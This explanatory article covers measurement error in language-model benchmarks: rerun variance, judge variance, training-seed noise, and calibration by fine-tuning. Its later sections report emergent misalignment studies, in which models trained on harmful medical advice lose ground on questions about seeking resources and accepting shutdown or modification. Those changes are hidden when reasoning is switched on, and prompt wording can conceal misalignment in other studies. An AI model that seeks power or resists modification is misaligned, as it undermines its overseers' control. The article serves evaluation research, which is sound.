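If the updated model had the same within-question variance, its gain from 70% to 73% would be significant on these 500 questions with four answers per question, but not with one. A real change equal to the significance threshold would still go undetected about half the time. The minimum detectable change, defined here as the change an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting, is about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.0 points with one answer per question and 2.5 with four.

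An update usually helps on some questions more than others, so ω² is no longer zero. If ω² is 0.02, the standard error with four answers per question rises from 0.9 to 1.1 points, and more reruns cannot bring it below 0.6. An evaluator needs to include ω² to claim that the model has become better at this kind of question, but can leave it out when asking only whether the model now does better on these 500 questions.

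Reruns are worthwhile if within-question variance is large compared with ω². Wang measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, in paired comparisons, within-question variance was typically the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per question reduced it to between 2 and 4.

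Wang also shows how to estimate run-to-run error from only a few runs, by calculating the variance within each question and averaging over questions. This is more precise than taking the standard deviation of the total scores, which gives a very rough estimate when there are only three or five runs. In Wang's example of 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate was about 500 times smaller. The method assumes that random variation on one question is independent of random variation on the others. If a server fault spoils many answers at once, that assumption fails, and the total scores vary more than the question-level estimate predicts. Comparing the two estimates can reveal such problems, but it needs a fair number of runs.

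Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce within-question variance. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always correctly answers the questions where its chance was above one half and always fails the rest. The within-question variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and reruns cannot reduce that. Lowering the temperature can also change the true score. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at zero. The option isn't always available, either. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automated grading, did not allow a temperature below 1.

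Counting four answers to the same question as four separate questions makes the standard error too small. So does treating related questions as independent. For example, DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large.

Researchers can directly observe the effect of question choice by using a benchmark that generates its own questions. *DERELAB* (2026) reports the scores of eight models on 20 newly generated sets of reasoning questions. The intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient, was 0.949. This high value partly reflects differences among the eight models and the test conditions, so it does not show that the benchmark could detect a small update to one model.

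### Dividing the variance further

Changing the wording of the prompt or the judge can also change a score, and Miller's formula holds both fixed. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed in the 1960s and 1970s, extends the same arithmetic to any source of variation that an evaluator can vary. The evaluator tries every question with several prompts, several judges and several runs, and estimates a separate variance for each source. For one model, the variance of the average score is then roughly:

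question variance ÷ questions + prompt variance ÷ prompts + judge variance ÷ judges + run variance ÷ (questions × prompts × judges × runs)

The full formula also has terms for combinations, such as a judge that is unusually strict on one type of question. Error from judges shrinks only if the evaluator uses more judges, and the same holds for questions and prompts. If judges' average scores differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, a score from one judge carries that uncertainty whether the benchmark has 500 questions or 50,000. After estimating the variances in a small pilot, the evaluator can try different numbers of questions, prompts and judges in the formula to find the cheapest design that is precise enough. The pilot needs repeated runs because, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a single wrong answer could mean either that the model is weak on that question or that it answered wrongly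 by chance.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this approach to AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which LLM judges decide whether responses are safe. Differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and interactions between judges and particular items or prompts accounted for another 29%. Prompt wording alone and repeated runs each contributed less than 0.5%. In this test and one on political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

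When an evaluation relies on one LLM judge and one prompt, collecting more data can make its confidence interval more misleading. Messing compared models using human preference data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and had LLM judges rate the same answers. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around one judge's verdict.

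These corrections apply to a model's absolute score. The difference between two versions' scores needs less correction if the same judge scores both on the same prompts, because equal strictness toward both versions lowers both scores and largely cancels out. Any bias toward one version's style remains in the difference.

Messing and Wang give different advice about reruns because they were estimating different things. Messing estimated a model's overall accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, and found that asking each question three times was wasteful. About 80% of the variance came from differences between questions, so adding new questions helps most. Wang compared models on the same questions and recommends averaging over repeated answers. In that comparison, question difficulty cancels out, and random variation between repeated answers is often the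 larger part of the remaining variance.

Some published error bars include only the variation between reruns, so Messing treats them as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard. After Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and the software around the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

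### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

A model can answer one wording of a question the same way every time but answer another wording differently. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, therefore measured sampling stability and perturbation stability separately. Sampling stability is how closely a model's answers agree when the prompt is identical, which is test-retest reliability in the strict sense. Perturbation stability is how closely they agree when irrelevant details of the prompt change, which is nearer to Cronbach's coefficient of equivalence.

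The researchers offered models a choice between a 50% chance of winning 20 game tokens and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens, and presented each of the eleven payments 50 times. They used the choices to estimate the certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the model treats as equal to the gamble. They then changed the order of the options, the response format, and whether the model saw all eleven payments together or separately. They also tried 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences that should not have mattered, such as a remark that a financial advisor would review the answer.

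The first column of figures below shows the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent for an unchanged prompt. The other columns show the largest gaps between versions of the prompt, excluding the most variable fifth of the rewordings. All figures are in game tokens, and larger numbers mean less stability.

| Model | Same prompt | Order | Together or separate | Response format | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
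| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the four models, but the paper's figures show that the model was the least stable on every measure. Its certainty equivalent changed by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the payments were shown together or separately, which repeated runs of either version would not have revealed. The first column is not directly comparable with the others, because the largest gap between versions tends to grow with the number of versions.

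Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Both kinds of variation mostly shrank from one generation to the next, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. The researchers think this is because newer models more often calculate the gamble's expected value (10 tokens) and choose accordingly, so the wording makes little difference.

High repeatability on tasks with a calculable answer may not extend to tasks without one. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) reports an experiment in which models repeatedly identified the main themes in the same customer comments. On a measure of how much the themes changed between runs, where 0 means no change, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.706 and Claude Fable 5, the most stable of the eligible models, scored 0.616. Because the same model can be almost perfectly repeatable on one task and highly variable on another,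 an evaluator has to measure run-to-run error on the task in question.

### Other training runs

Each of these measurements describes a single set of weights. With software like Thinking Machines Lab's and a temperature of zero, a snapshot can give identical answers on every run, so its run-to-run error is zero. If the developer trained the model again on the same data with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), the weights would be different and the true score might be too, but rerunning the first model would not reveal by how much.

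Suppose a developer retrains a model with better data and its score rises by 3 points, with a standard error of 0.9. The evaluator can conclude that the new snapshot does better than the old one on these questions, but not yet that the better data caused the gain, because retraining on the old data might have changed the score just as much.

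## Retraining with only the random seed or stopping point changed

Whether that 3-point gain is real depends on what the evaluator is comparing. A customer choosing between the old and new snapshots cares about those two sets of weights, while a developer deciding whether to keep using the better data cares about the training recipe (the data, settings and procedure), which would produce somewhat different weights each time. The random seed determines, for example, the starting weights and the order in which the model sees its data. A lucky data order isn't part of a better recipe, so the developer has to treat its effect as noise.

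### One set of weights or the recipe behind it

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, divide the variance of a benchmark score along these lines:

variance of score = average variance for fixed weights + variance of true scores across training runs

The variance across training runs can be much larger than the variance for fixed weights. Zhan and colleagues trained small models to predict quantities such as bicycle rentals. For each combination of method and amount of data, they did 50 training runs, each with a new sample of training data. In the worst case, a single run had only a 5.9% chance of scoring within 10% of the average run. Language models may behave quite differently, but the formula applies to them too.

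Suppose retraining on either recipe changes the true score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the gain is then 0.9 points when comparing the two snapshots and √(0.9² + 1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.3 points, when comparing the recipes. The gain is 3.3 standard errors for the snapshots but 1.3 for the recipes, so the difference between the snapshots is real but could easily be due to chance in training rather than a better recipe. Sampling more answers per question would reduce only the 0.9-point component, leaving a standard error of at least 2.1 points for the recipes. Training and testing five models on each recipe would reduce it to about 1.0 point.

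*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of faithful reasoning, used reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy to train three models that differed only in their seed. The measured effects on "behavioral dependence" were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant for its own model. A study that trained only one model could therefore have reported either a positive or a negative effect of the reward, depending on the seed.

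Under classical test theory, a retrained model is a new subject with its own true score. Differences between seeds therefore count as error only when the evaluator wants to measure the training recipe.

### The last checkpoints of a training run

Training many copies of a model is expensive, so in *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this variation more cheaply from checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. They wanted to find benchmarks that help developers choose training data by experimenting on small models.

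The researchers trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters (weights) on the same data. Ten differed only in their initial weights and ten only in the order of the data. They also evaluated the final 30 checkpoints, saved 1,000 training steps apart, of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter training run. A developer using the same recipe and seed could have released a model with a noticeably different score by stopping slightly earlier.

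Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise and signal as follows:

noise = standard deviation of the final checkpoints' scores ÷ their mean

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score, across models trained with similar amounts of computation

The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise. In one comparison, MMLU and CommonsenseQA had almost the same signal (0.054 and 0.056), but MMLU had less noise (0.004 versus 0.010). Their ratios were about 14 and 6, so MMLU separated the models more clearly.

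The researchers then tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts its decision accuracy, which is how often small models rank a pair of training datasets in the same order as large models do. They used small and large models trained on each of 25 datasets. The ratio explained 63% of the differences in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise was a good predictor alone.

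Like a reliability coefficient, the ratio depends on which models are compared. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the ratio was 39.8 among models comparable to the smallest OLMo 2 model and 8.2 among those comparable to the largest. The ratio was lower for the larger models because their scores were much closer together, even though their noise was slightly lower.

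Adding questions to a benchmark does not always reduce noise between checkpoints. AutoBencher, with about 30,000 machine-written questions, was noisier than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy. A larger benchmark measures real differences between checkpoints more precisely but does not remove them.

Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks whose scores varied more across the final checkpoints of a training run also varied more between seeds (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). Variation across the final checkpoints correlated strongly with variation over the whole run (R² = 0.95). They therefore use the variation across final checkpoints as a stand-in for seed noise, since developers usually have those checkpoints already.

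These correlations are calculated across benchmarks, so they show which benchmarks are noisier but not how large the seed noise is. If the standard deviation between seeds were always three times that between late checkpoints, the correlation would be perfect, but using the checkpoints to estimate seed noise would still give a figure three times too small. A developer who wants an error bar for a training recipe needs to retrain at least a few models to estimate this ratio, and a ratio measured at 1 billion parameters may not hold for larger models.

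The noise estimate is also unreliable with too few checkpoints. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, estimates from five checkpoints fell within 20% of the estimate from all 30 less than half the time on most benchmarks. Estimates from 20 checkpoints usually did so more than 90% of the time, partly because those 20 made up two-thirds of the full set.

### Averaging scores and averaging weights

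An evaluator can average the scores of the last several checkpoints instead of relying on the final one. Heineman and colleagues did this for models with 60 million parameters and for the 1-billion-parameter models whose ranking the smaller models were meant to predict. For the average over all 30 benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Results for single benchmarks were mixed. Decision accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag, for example, but fell from 90.0% to 89.3% on MMLU Pro. These figures are based on the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which is less noisy than counting right and wrong answers.

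The score averaged across checkpoints is a better estimate of the performance a training run reached, but it isn't the score of any model that a customer can use. Averaging also doesn't reduce seed noise, because all the checkpoints come from one run.

Developers sometimes average the weights from several training runs, which creates a new model with its own true score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes repeating midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data after the main pretraining, with the data in three different orders. On each of six data mixtures, the model with averaged weights equaled or beat the best of the three separate models. An evaluator who wants to know how much data order matters would need the three models' separate scores.

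In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used Heineman's method to choose the benchmarks for developing a later family of models. They measured noise over the final 50 checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and signal across ten other models trained with similar amounts of computation. As a result, they replaced 1,000-question samples with full benchmarks where they could. They also dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between favoring "yes" and "no" from one checkpoint to the next.

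### Safety scores after harmless fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seed noise matters for safety tests too. They removed anything related to safety from two collections of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, and fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds for five epochs (passes through the data) and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They then gave every checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the model fulfilled, as judged by an LLM.

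Fine-tuning raised the average harmfulness score in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. Scores varied most for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

Some of this 9-point spread comes from randomness in the answers, which the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests and an average score near 0.78, independent variation in the answers would give one score a standard deviation of at most 2 points. Five such scores would span about 4.6 points on average. The seed probably accounts for much of the spread, although the researchers picked out this case because its spread was the largest of 20.

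Fraser and colleagues also scored individual models five times each. The scores of fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the original models. One possible reason is that the original models consistently refused many requests, while the fine-tuned models were less consistent. An evaluator who measures the standard error before an update and assumes it stays the same afterwards could therefore mistake noise for a change in safety.

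As a control, the researchers had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, again with five seeds. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it fell. This suggests that the new content in the original answers caused most of the rise in average harmfulness, and that the fine-tuning process itself contributed little. Developers could use the same control to measure how much a score changes when a model is trained but learns almost nothing new.

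The result did not hold when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same datasets through OpenAI's commercial service. The model's harmfulness score fell. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning, which an outside evaluator cannot hold constant.

### The same accuracy with different answers

Models fine-tuned with different seeds can also get the same overall score while giving different answers on individual test items. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned one model with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks, then measured how often each pair of resulting models gave the same answer.

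| Task | Average agreement between two seeds |
|---|---|
| SST2 (is a film review positive?) | 98.1% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 94.8% |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version (does one sentence follow from another?) | 71.8% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 67.6% |

These agreement figures are more useful than the paper's figures for the "variance" of accuracy, which are ambiguous because the formula given for variance takes a square root and so defines a standard deviation. On either reading, accuracy on BoolQ had a standard deviation of less than half a point, yet two seeds gave different answers to about one question in twenty. Most of those differences canceled out in the overall accuracy.

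One of the MRPC results in Zhou and colleagues' paper must be a mistake. They report an average accuracy of 90.3% on this test of recognizing paraphrases, but say that two seeds were both right on only 52.3% of questions. Two models that are each right about 90% of the time must both be right on at least 80% of the questions. The paper's COPA figures are consistent. Two seeds were both right on 57% of questions and disagreed on 32.4%. Each question has two choices, so one seed must be right whenever they disagree. Average accuracy should therefore be 57% plus half of 32.4%, or 73.2%, which is what the paper reports.

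All of these results come from RoBERTa-large, a small model from 2019 that the researchers trained separately for each task. Agreement between current models could be higher or lower, and researchers would have to measure it separately.

### Reinforcement learning and larger models

In 2026, several groups retrained larger models with three seeds. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) covers a 9-billion-parameter model, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers programming models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and *MLToolBench* (2026) covers a 35-billion-parameter agent that does machine-learning tasks. All three studies used reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) instead fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on written examples of reasoning in Greek.

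| Source | Parameters | Test | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | 9 billion | Average of 14 benchmarks | 0.3 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | Difficult programming problems | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | Difficult programming problems | Below 0.5 |
| *MLToolBench* | 35 billion | Machine-learning tasks | 1.0 |
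| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 35 billion | Greek reasoning questions | 4.4 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. The low-scoring model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so some of the gap may come from formatting rather than worse reasoning. Other properties hardly changed, as all three models reasoned in Greek and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

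They also calculated how many training runs a comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ when the standard deviation between seeds is σ, each recipe needs about

runs = 2 × (3.24 × σ ÷ Δ)²

With a σ of 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with a σ of 0.3 points, the same formula gives three runs to detect a gain of just 1 point, though it is somewhat optimistic for so few runs.

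Three seeds give only a rough estimate of σ. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it, which is 2.3 to 27.7 for the estimate of 4.4 points and 0.5 to 6.3 for the 1.0 in the table. The differences between rows could therefore partly be chance. Averaging over 14 benchmarks also makes a score vary less, while the score on a single benchmark can change a lot if one model doesn't follow the answer format.

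Using the same seeds for two training methods does not obviously make the comparison between them less noisy. In the 9-billion-parameter experiment, both methods were trained with the same three seeds, and the newer one scored higher by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. These gains have a standard deviation of 0.61, whereas unrelated runs with the same spreads would give about 0.47. Two methods that start from the same seed can diverge early in training and have little in common afterwards, unlike two models that answer the same questions.

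Retraining may not reproduce a result exactly, even with the same seed. *LODESTAR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a component that steers a fixed language model. Repeating the training with the same seed changed the average score by 0.1 points, while varying the seed that orders the training questions gave a standard deviation of 0.5.

### Models that developers train only once

Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model five times to get an error bar. Even for models with 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports one run for most configurations, because the experiments at that size already used about 1.07 trillion tokens. It reports three seeds only for the configuration that mattered most to its conclusions.

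A customer choosing between two releases can test the actual weights, so they don't need to know how much results vary between seeds. That variation matters when someone claims that a change in training caused an improvement, or expects the next model trained the same way to be equally good.

Repeat runs also matter less for early stages of training that two versions share. When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the old and new versions have the same pretraining, so chance variation in pretraining cannot explain the difference between them. The appropriate control is to repeat the update from the same starting weights, as *MLToolBench* did. This takes much less computing than starting again. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the main pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 45 days, mostly on 1,024 processors. Two parallel midtraining runs, including combining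 and evaluating them, took about a day and a half on the same number. Repeating only the update cannot show how a different pretraining run would have responded to it.

Developers can also measure seed noise on small models and assume that it carries over to larger ones. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of web data for pretraining, trained five seeds only at its smallest model size, 400 million parameters, and called this common practice. This choice is probably cautious in some respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Only the larger models grew more alike again late in training. The programming models in the table show the same tendency.

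The spread among small models is not a safe upper limit for larger ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the largest spread in the table in one of the table's two largest models. Similar token probabilities also do not guarantee similar benchmark scores, and the spread depends on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight seeds, even when the data order was fixed, although HellaSwag scores were relatively stable.

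Outside evaluators usually have none of these options, because they receive only one old snapshot and one new one. They can measure the difference between the two as precisely as they like, but to judge the training recipe they would have to borrow an estimate of seed noise from someone else's model. A 3-point gain would be convincing if that estimate were 0.3 points, but would mean very little if it were 4.4.

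## Fine-tuning by known amounts to calibrate an evaluation

Repeated runs and retrained copies show how much a score varies by chance, but not whether it would respond to a real change in the model. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kg, for example, gives perfectly repeatable readings. To check a scale, a laboratory therefore weighs one object twice and then weighs objects of known mass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies this procedure to tests of how language models behave.

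The method has four steps. The evaluator first runs a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, so the true difference is zero. The evaluator then fine-tunes the model to produce changes of known strength and checks that the score responds. Next, the evaluator works out how much of the noise comes from the model and how much from the scorer, and how small a change the test can reliably detect. Finally, if a comparison finds no change, the evaluator calculates how large a change could still be present.

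### Training sets with a known share of harmful answers

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B writes out its reasoning before answering unless the user switches this off, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly. Every medical training set contained the same 6,000 questions. Each question had a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, so Kaplan could vary the share of harmful answers without changing the questions or the amount of training. Qwen had eleven versions of the set, ranging from 0% to 100% harmful answers.

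Training a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Most of the test questions therefore had nothing to do with medicine. Thirty of them, each worded six ways, were about self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down resources or access its task did not require. Another thirty were about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 were harmful requests that it should refuse. A separate language model classified each answer, and the score is the percentage that were aligned, meaning the model declined, accepted or refused as it should.

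The main comparisons use the model fine-tuned only on correct advice as the reference, rather than the original model. Fine-tuning can change behavior regardless of what the training data contain, as Fraser and colleagues found with ordinary questions and answers. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with its reasoning turned off. An evaluator who used the original models as the reference would have blamed those drops on the harmful advice.

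The reference training set also has to match the harmful one in style. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. As few as 40 safe examples seemed to undo the harm and protect the model against the second round of risky training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round did misalign the model.

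### The null test

Kaplan collected two samples of answers from each of 40 combinations of weights and settings. On self-interest, the two samples differed by 0.6 points on average and by about 3 points in a typical case. The average is presumably smaller because positive and negative differences partly cancel. The 95% confidence interval for the self-interest difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in one case for the questions about being stopped or modified and in none for harmful requests.

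A biased scorer can pass this null test. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, the two samples come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing and the expected difference is zero for any scorer. A null test can, however, expose a fault in the software or the analysis. Kaplan's study, which dealt with ways to run models more cheaply, included a second null condition in which answers passed through different software that should not have affected their quality. During development, this condition revealed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in the model.

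The fine-tuning study makes the stronger claim that a scorer's biases cancel whenever the same scorer rates both versions. The null test supports this only for identical models, and one of the study's own results may be an exception. The classifier had to assign every reply to a category, including replies based on a misreading of the question. With reasoning off, Qwen appeared to improve by 5.0 points on self-interest after training on correct advice. When those replies were excluded, the gain was 2.5 points and no longer significant.

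### Noise and the smallest detectable change

When the classifier labeled 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Across six comparisons on self-interest, its inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and randomness in the models' replies accounted for 73% to 96%. The rest came from fine-tuning affecting some questions more than others. Even in the 16% case, a perfectly consistent classifier would reduce the standard error by only 8%, because √0.84 is 0.92, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it by 29%.

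These shares need not conflict with Messing's finding that the choice of judge mattered far more than repeated runs, because Messing compared several judges, while Kaplan measured how often one scorer contradicts itself. A scorer that makes the same mistake every time adds nothing to the 2% to 16%.

The standard error also determines the minimum detectable change. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Suppose the real change is d. The measured change will vary around d with a standard deviation of one standard error, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, d must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above it:

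minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For a 90% chance of detection, the evaluator multiplies the minimum detectable change by 1.16. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that smaller changes can still be detected. A change half the size of the original minimum would reach significance about 29% of the time.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions, so halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many questions. The table applies this rule to three of the self-interest comparisons, each of which used 30 questions.

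| Comparison | Typical share of aligned answers | Minimum detectable change | Questions needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful vs. correct advice | 95% | 3.2 points | 12 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct advice vs. original | 85% | 6.5 points | 51 |
| Llama: correct advice vs. original | 63% | 10.8 points | 140 |

The first row needs the fewest questions because Qwen's answers vary little when reasoning is on. On the 35 harmful requests, which had only one wording each, the minimum detectable change was between 11 and 23 points. Other benchmarks vary at least as widely. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests, gives values from 0.008 to 0.087 for twelve of its benchmarks, averaged over pairs drawn from nine models.

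Adding new questions to an evaluation is more informative than rewording existing ones. A model tends to answer all six wordings of a question alike. In the worst case, this tripled the variance of a comparison, so the 180 prompts provided about as much information as 60 independent ones. Many studies of emergent misalignment, including the one by Rao and colleagues, sample repeated answers to just eight questions. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, so a small change in a single model's rate means little.

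### How large a change could remain hidden

A comparison may find no difference because the test is too imprecise to detect one. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), which covers tools for studying the inside of models, recommends stating the detection limit in the sentence that reports a null result. Kaplan adds an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the bound combines two tests, one to rule out a large rise and one to rule out a large fall, each with a 5% error rate. Unlike the minimum detectable change, which describes the precision of a comparison, the bound also depends on the observed difference.

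| Comparison on self-interest | Measured change | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| The same with a second training seed | −2.3 | −4.3 to 0.0 | ±4.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |
| Llama: correct advice vs. original | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |

None of these changes was significant, but only the first two rows are good evidence that any change was small. The third row is compatible with a fall of 9 points.

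Even the first bound is probably too narrow. With reasoning on, the models trained on 75% harmful advice and on correct advice ran on different server instances, and the original model's score varied by up to about 3 points between instances. If such a difference hid part of a decline, the real change could have been almost 6 points. The bounds are also less rigorous than in the earlier study, where Kaplan chose the largest acceptable change (0.3 points on a seven-point scale) before collecting the data. In the fine-tuning study, the limits were set after the data were collected, though readers can still compare each bound with their own limit.

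### The same weights with reasoning on and off

The next table shows the change in the self-interest score, in points, relative to the same model trained on correct advice. The last column shows the shift in Qwen's internal activations as a percentage of the shift in the model trained only on harmful advice.

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's internal "power-seeking" reading |
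|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

An evaluator who tested Qwen only with reasoning on would have concluded that training on 75% harmful advice had no effect. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points below the reference. The gap was even larger on medical questions that were not in the training data, where the same model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

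Reasoning raised the scores of all versions of Qwen toward the top of the scale, where there is less room for differences, but this explains only part of the result. With reasoning off, training on 75% harmful advice multiplied the odds of an unaligned answer by about 5. The same increase in odds with reasoning on would have lowered the score from 96.6% to about 84%, which a test with a minimum detectable change of 3.2 points would almost certainly have detected.

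With reasoning on, the test could detect smaller changes in score but was worse at detecting changes in the weights. The smallest share of harmful fine-tuning data that produced a clear change in score was 90% with reasoning on and 50% with it off. Repeated runs of unchanged weights could not have shown this difference.

The reasoning setting is therefore part of the test, along with the questions and the scorer, and a model can change while its score under one setting stays the same. The timing of a score change can also mislead. If a developer updates the weights in March and shortens the default reasoning in June, a decline that the March update caused might not appear until June.

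Reasoning can also make answers less safe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in four sizes of the earlier Qwen3 model and found that reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but the smallest and largest ones riskier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), reasoning left 70% to 97% of outcomes unchanged, and mostly reduced excessive compliance while increasing excessive refusal, or the reverse. These studies compare the same weights with reasoning on and off, so they do not measure how an update changes safety. But they show that an evaluator cannot assume that either setting is the stricter test.

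An evaluation can also miss a change because of how its prompts are worded. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%.

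### Comparison with internal readings

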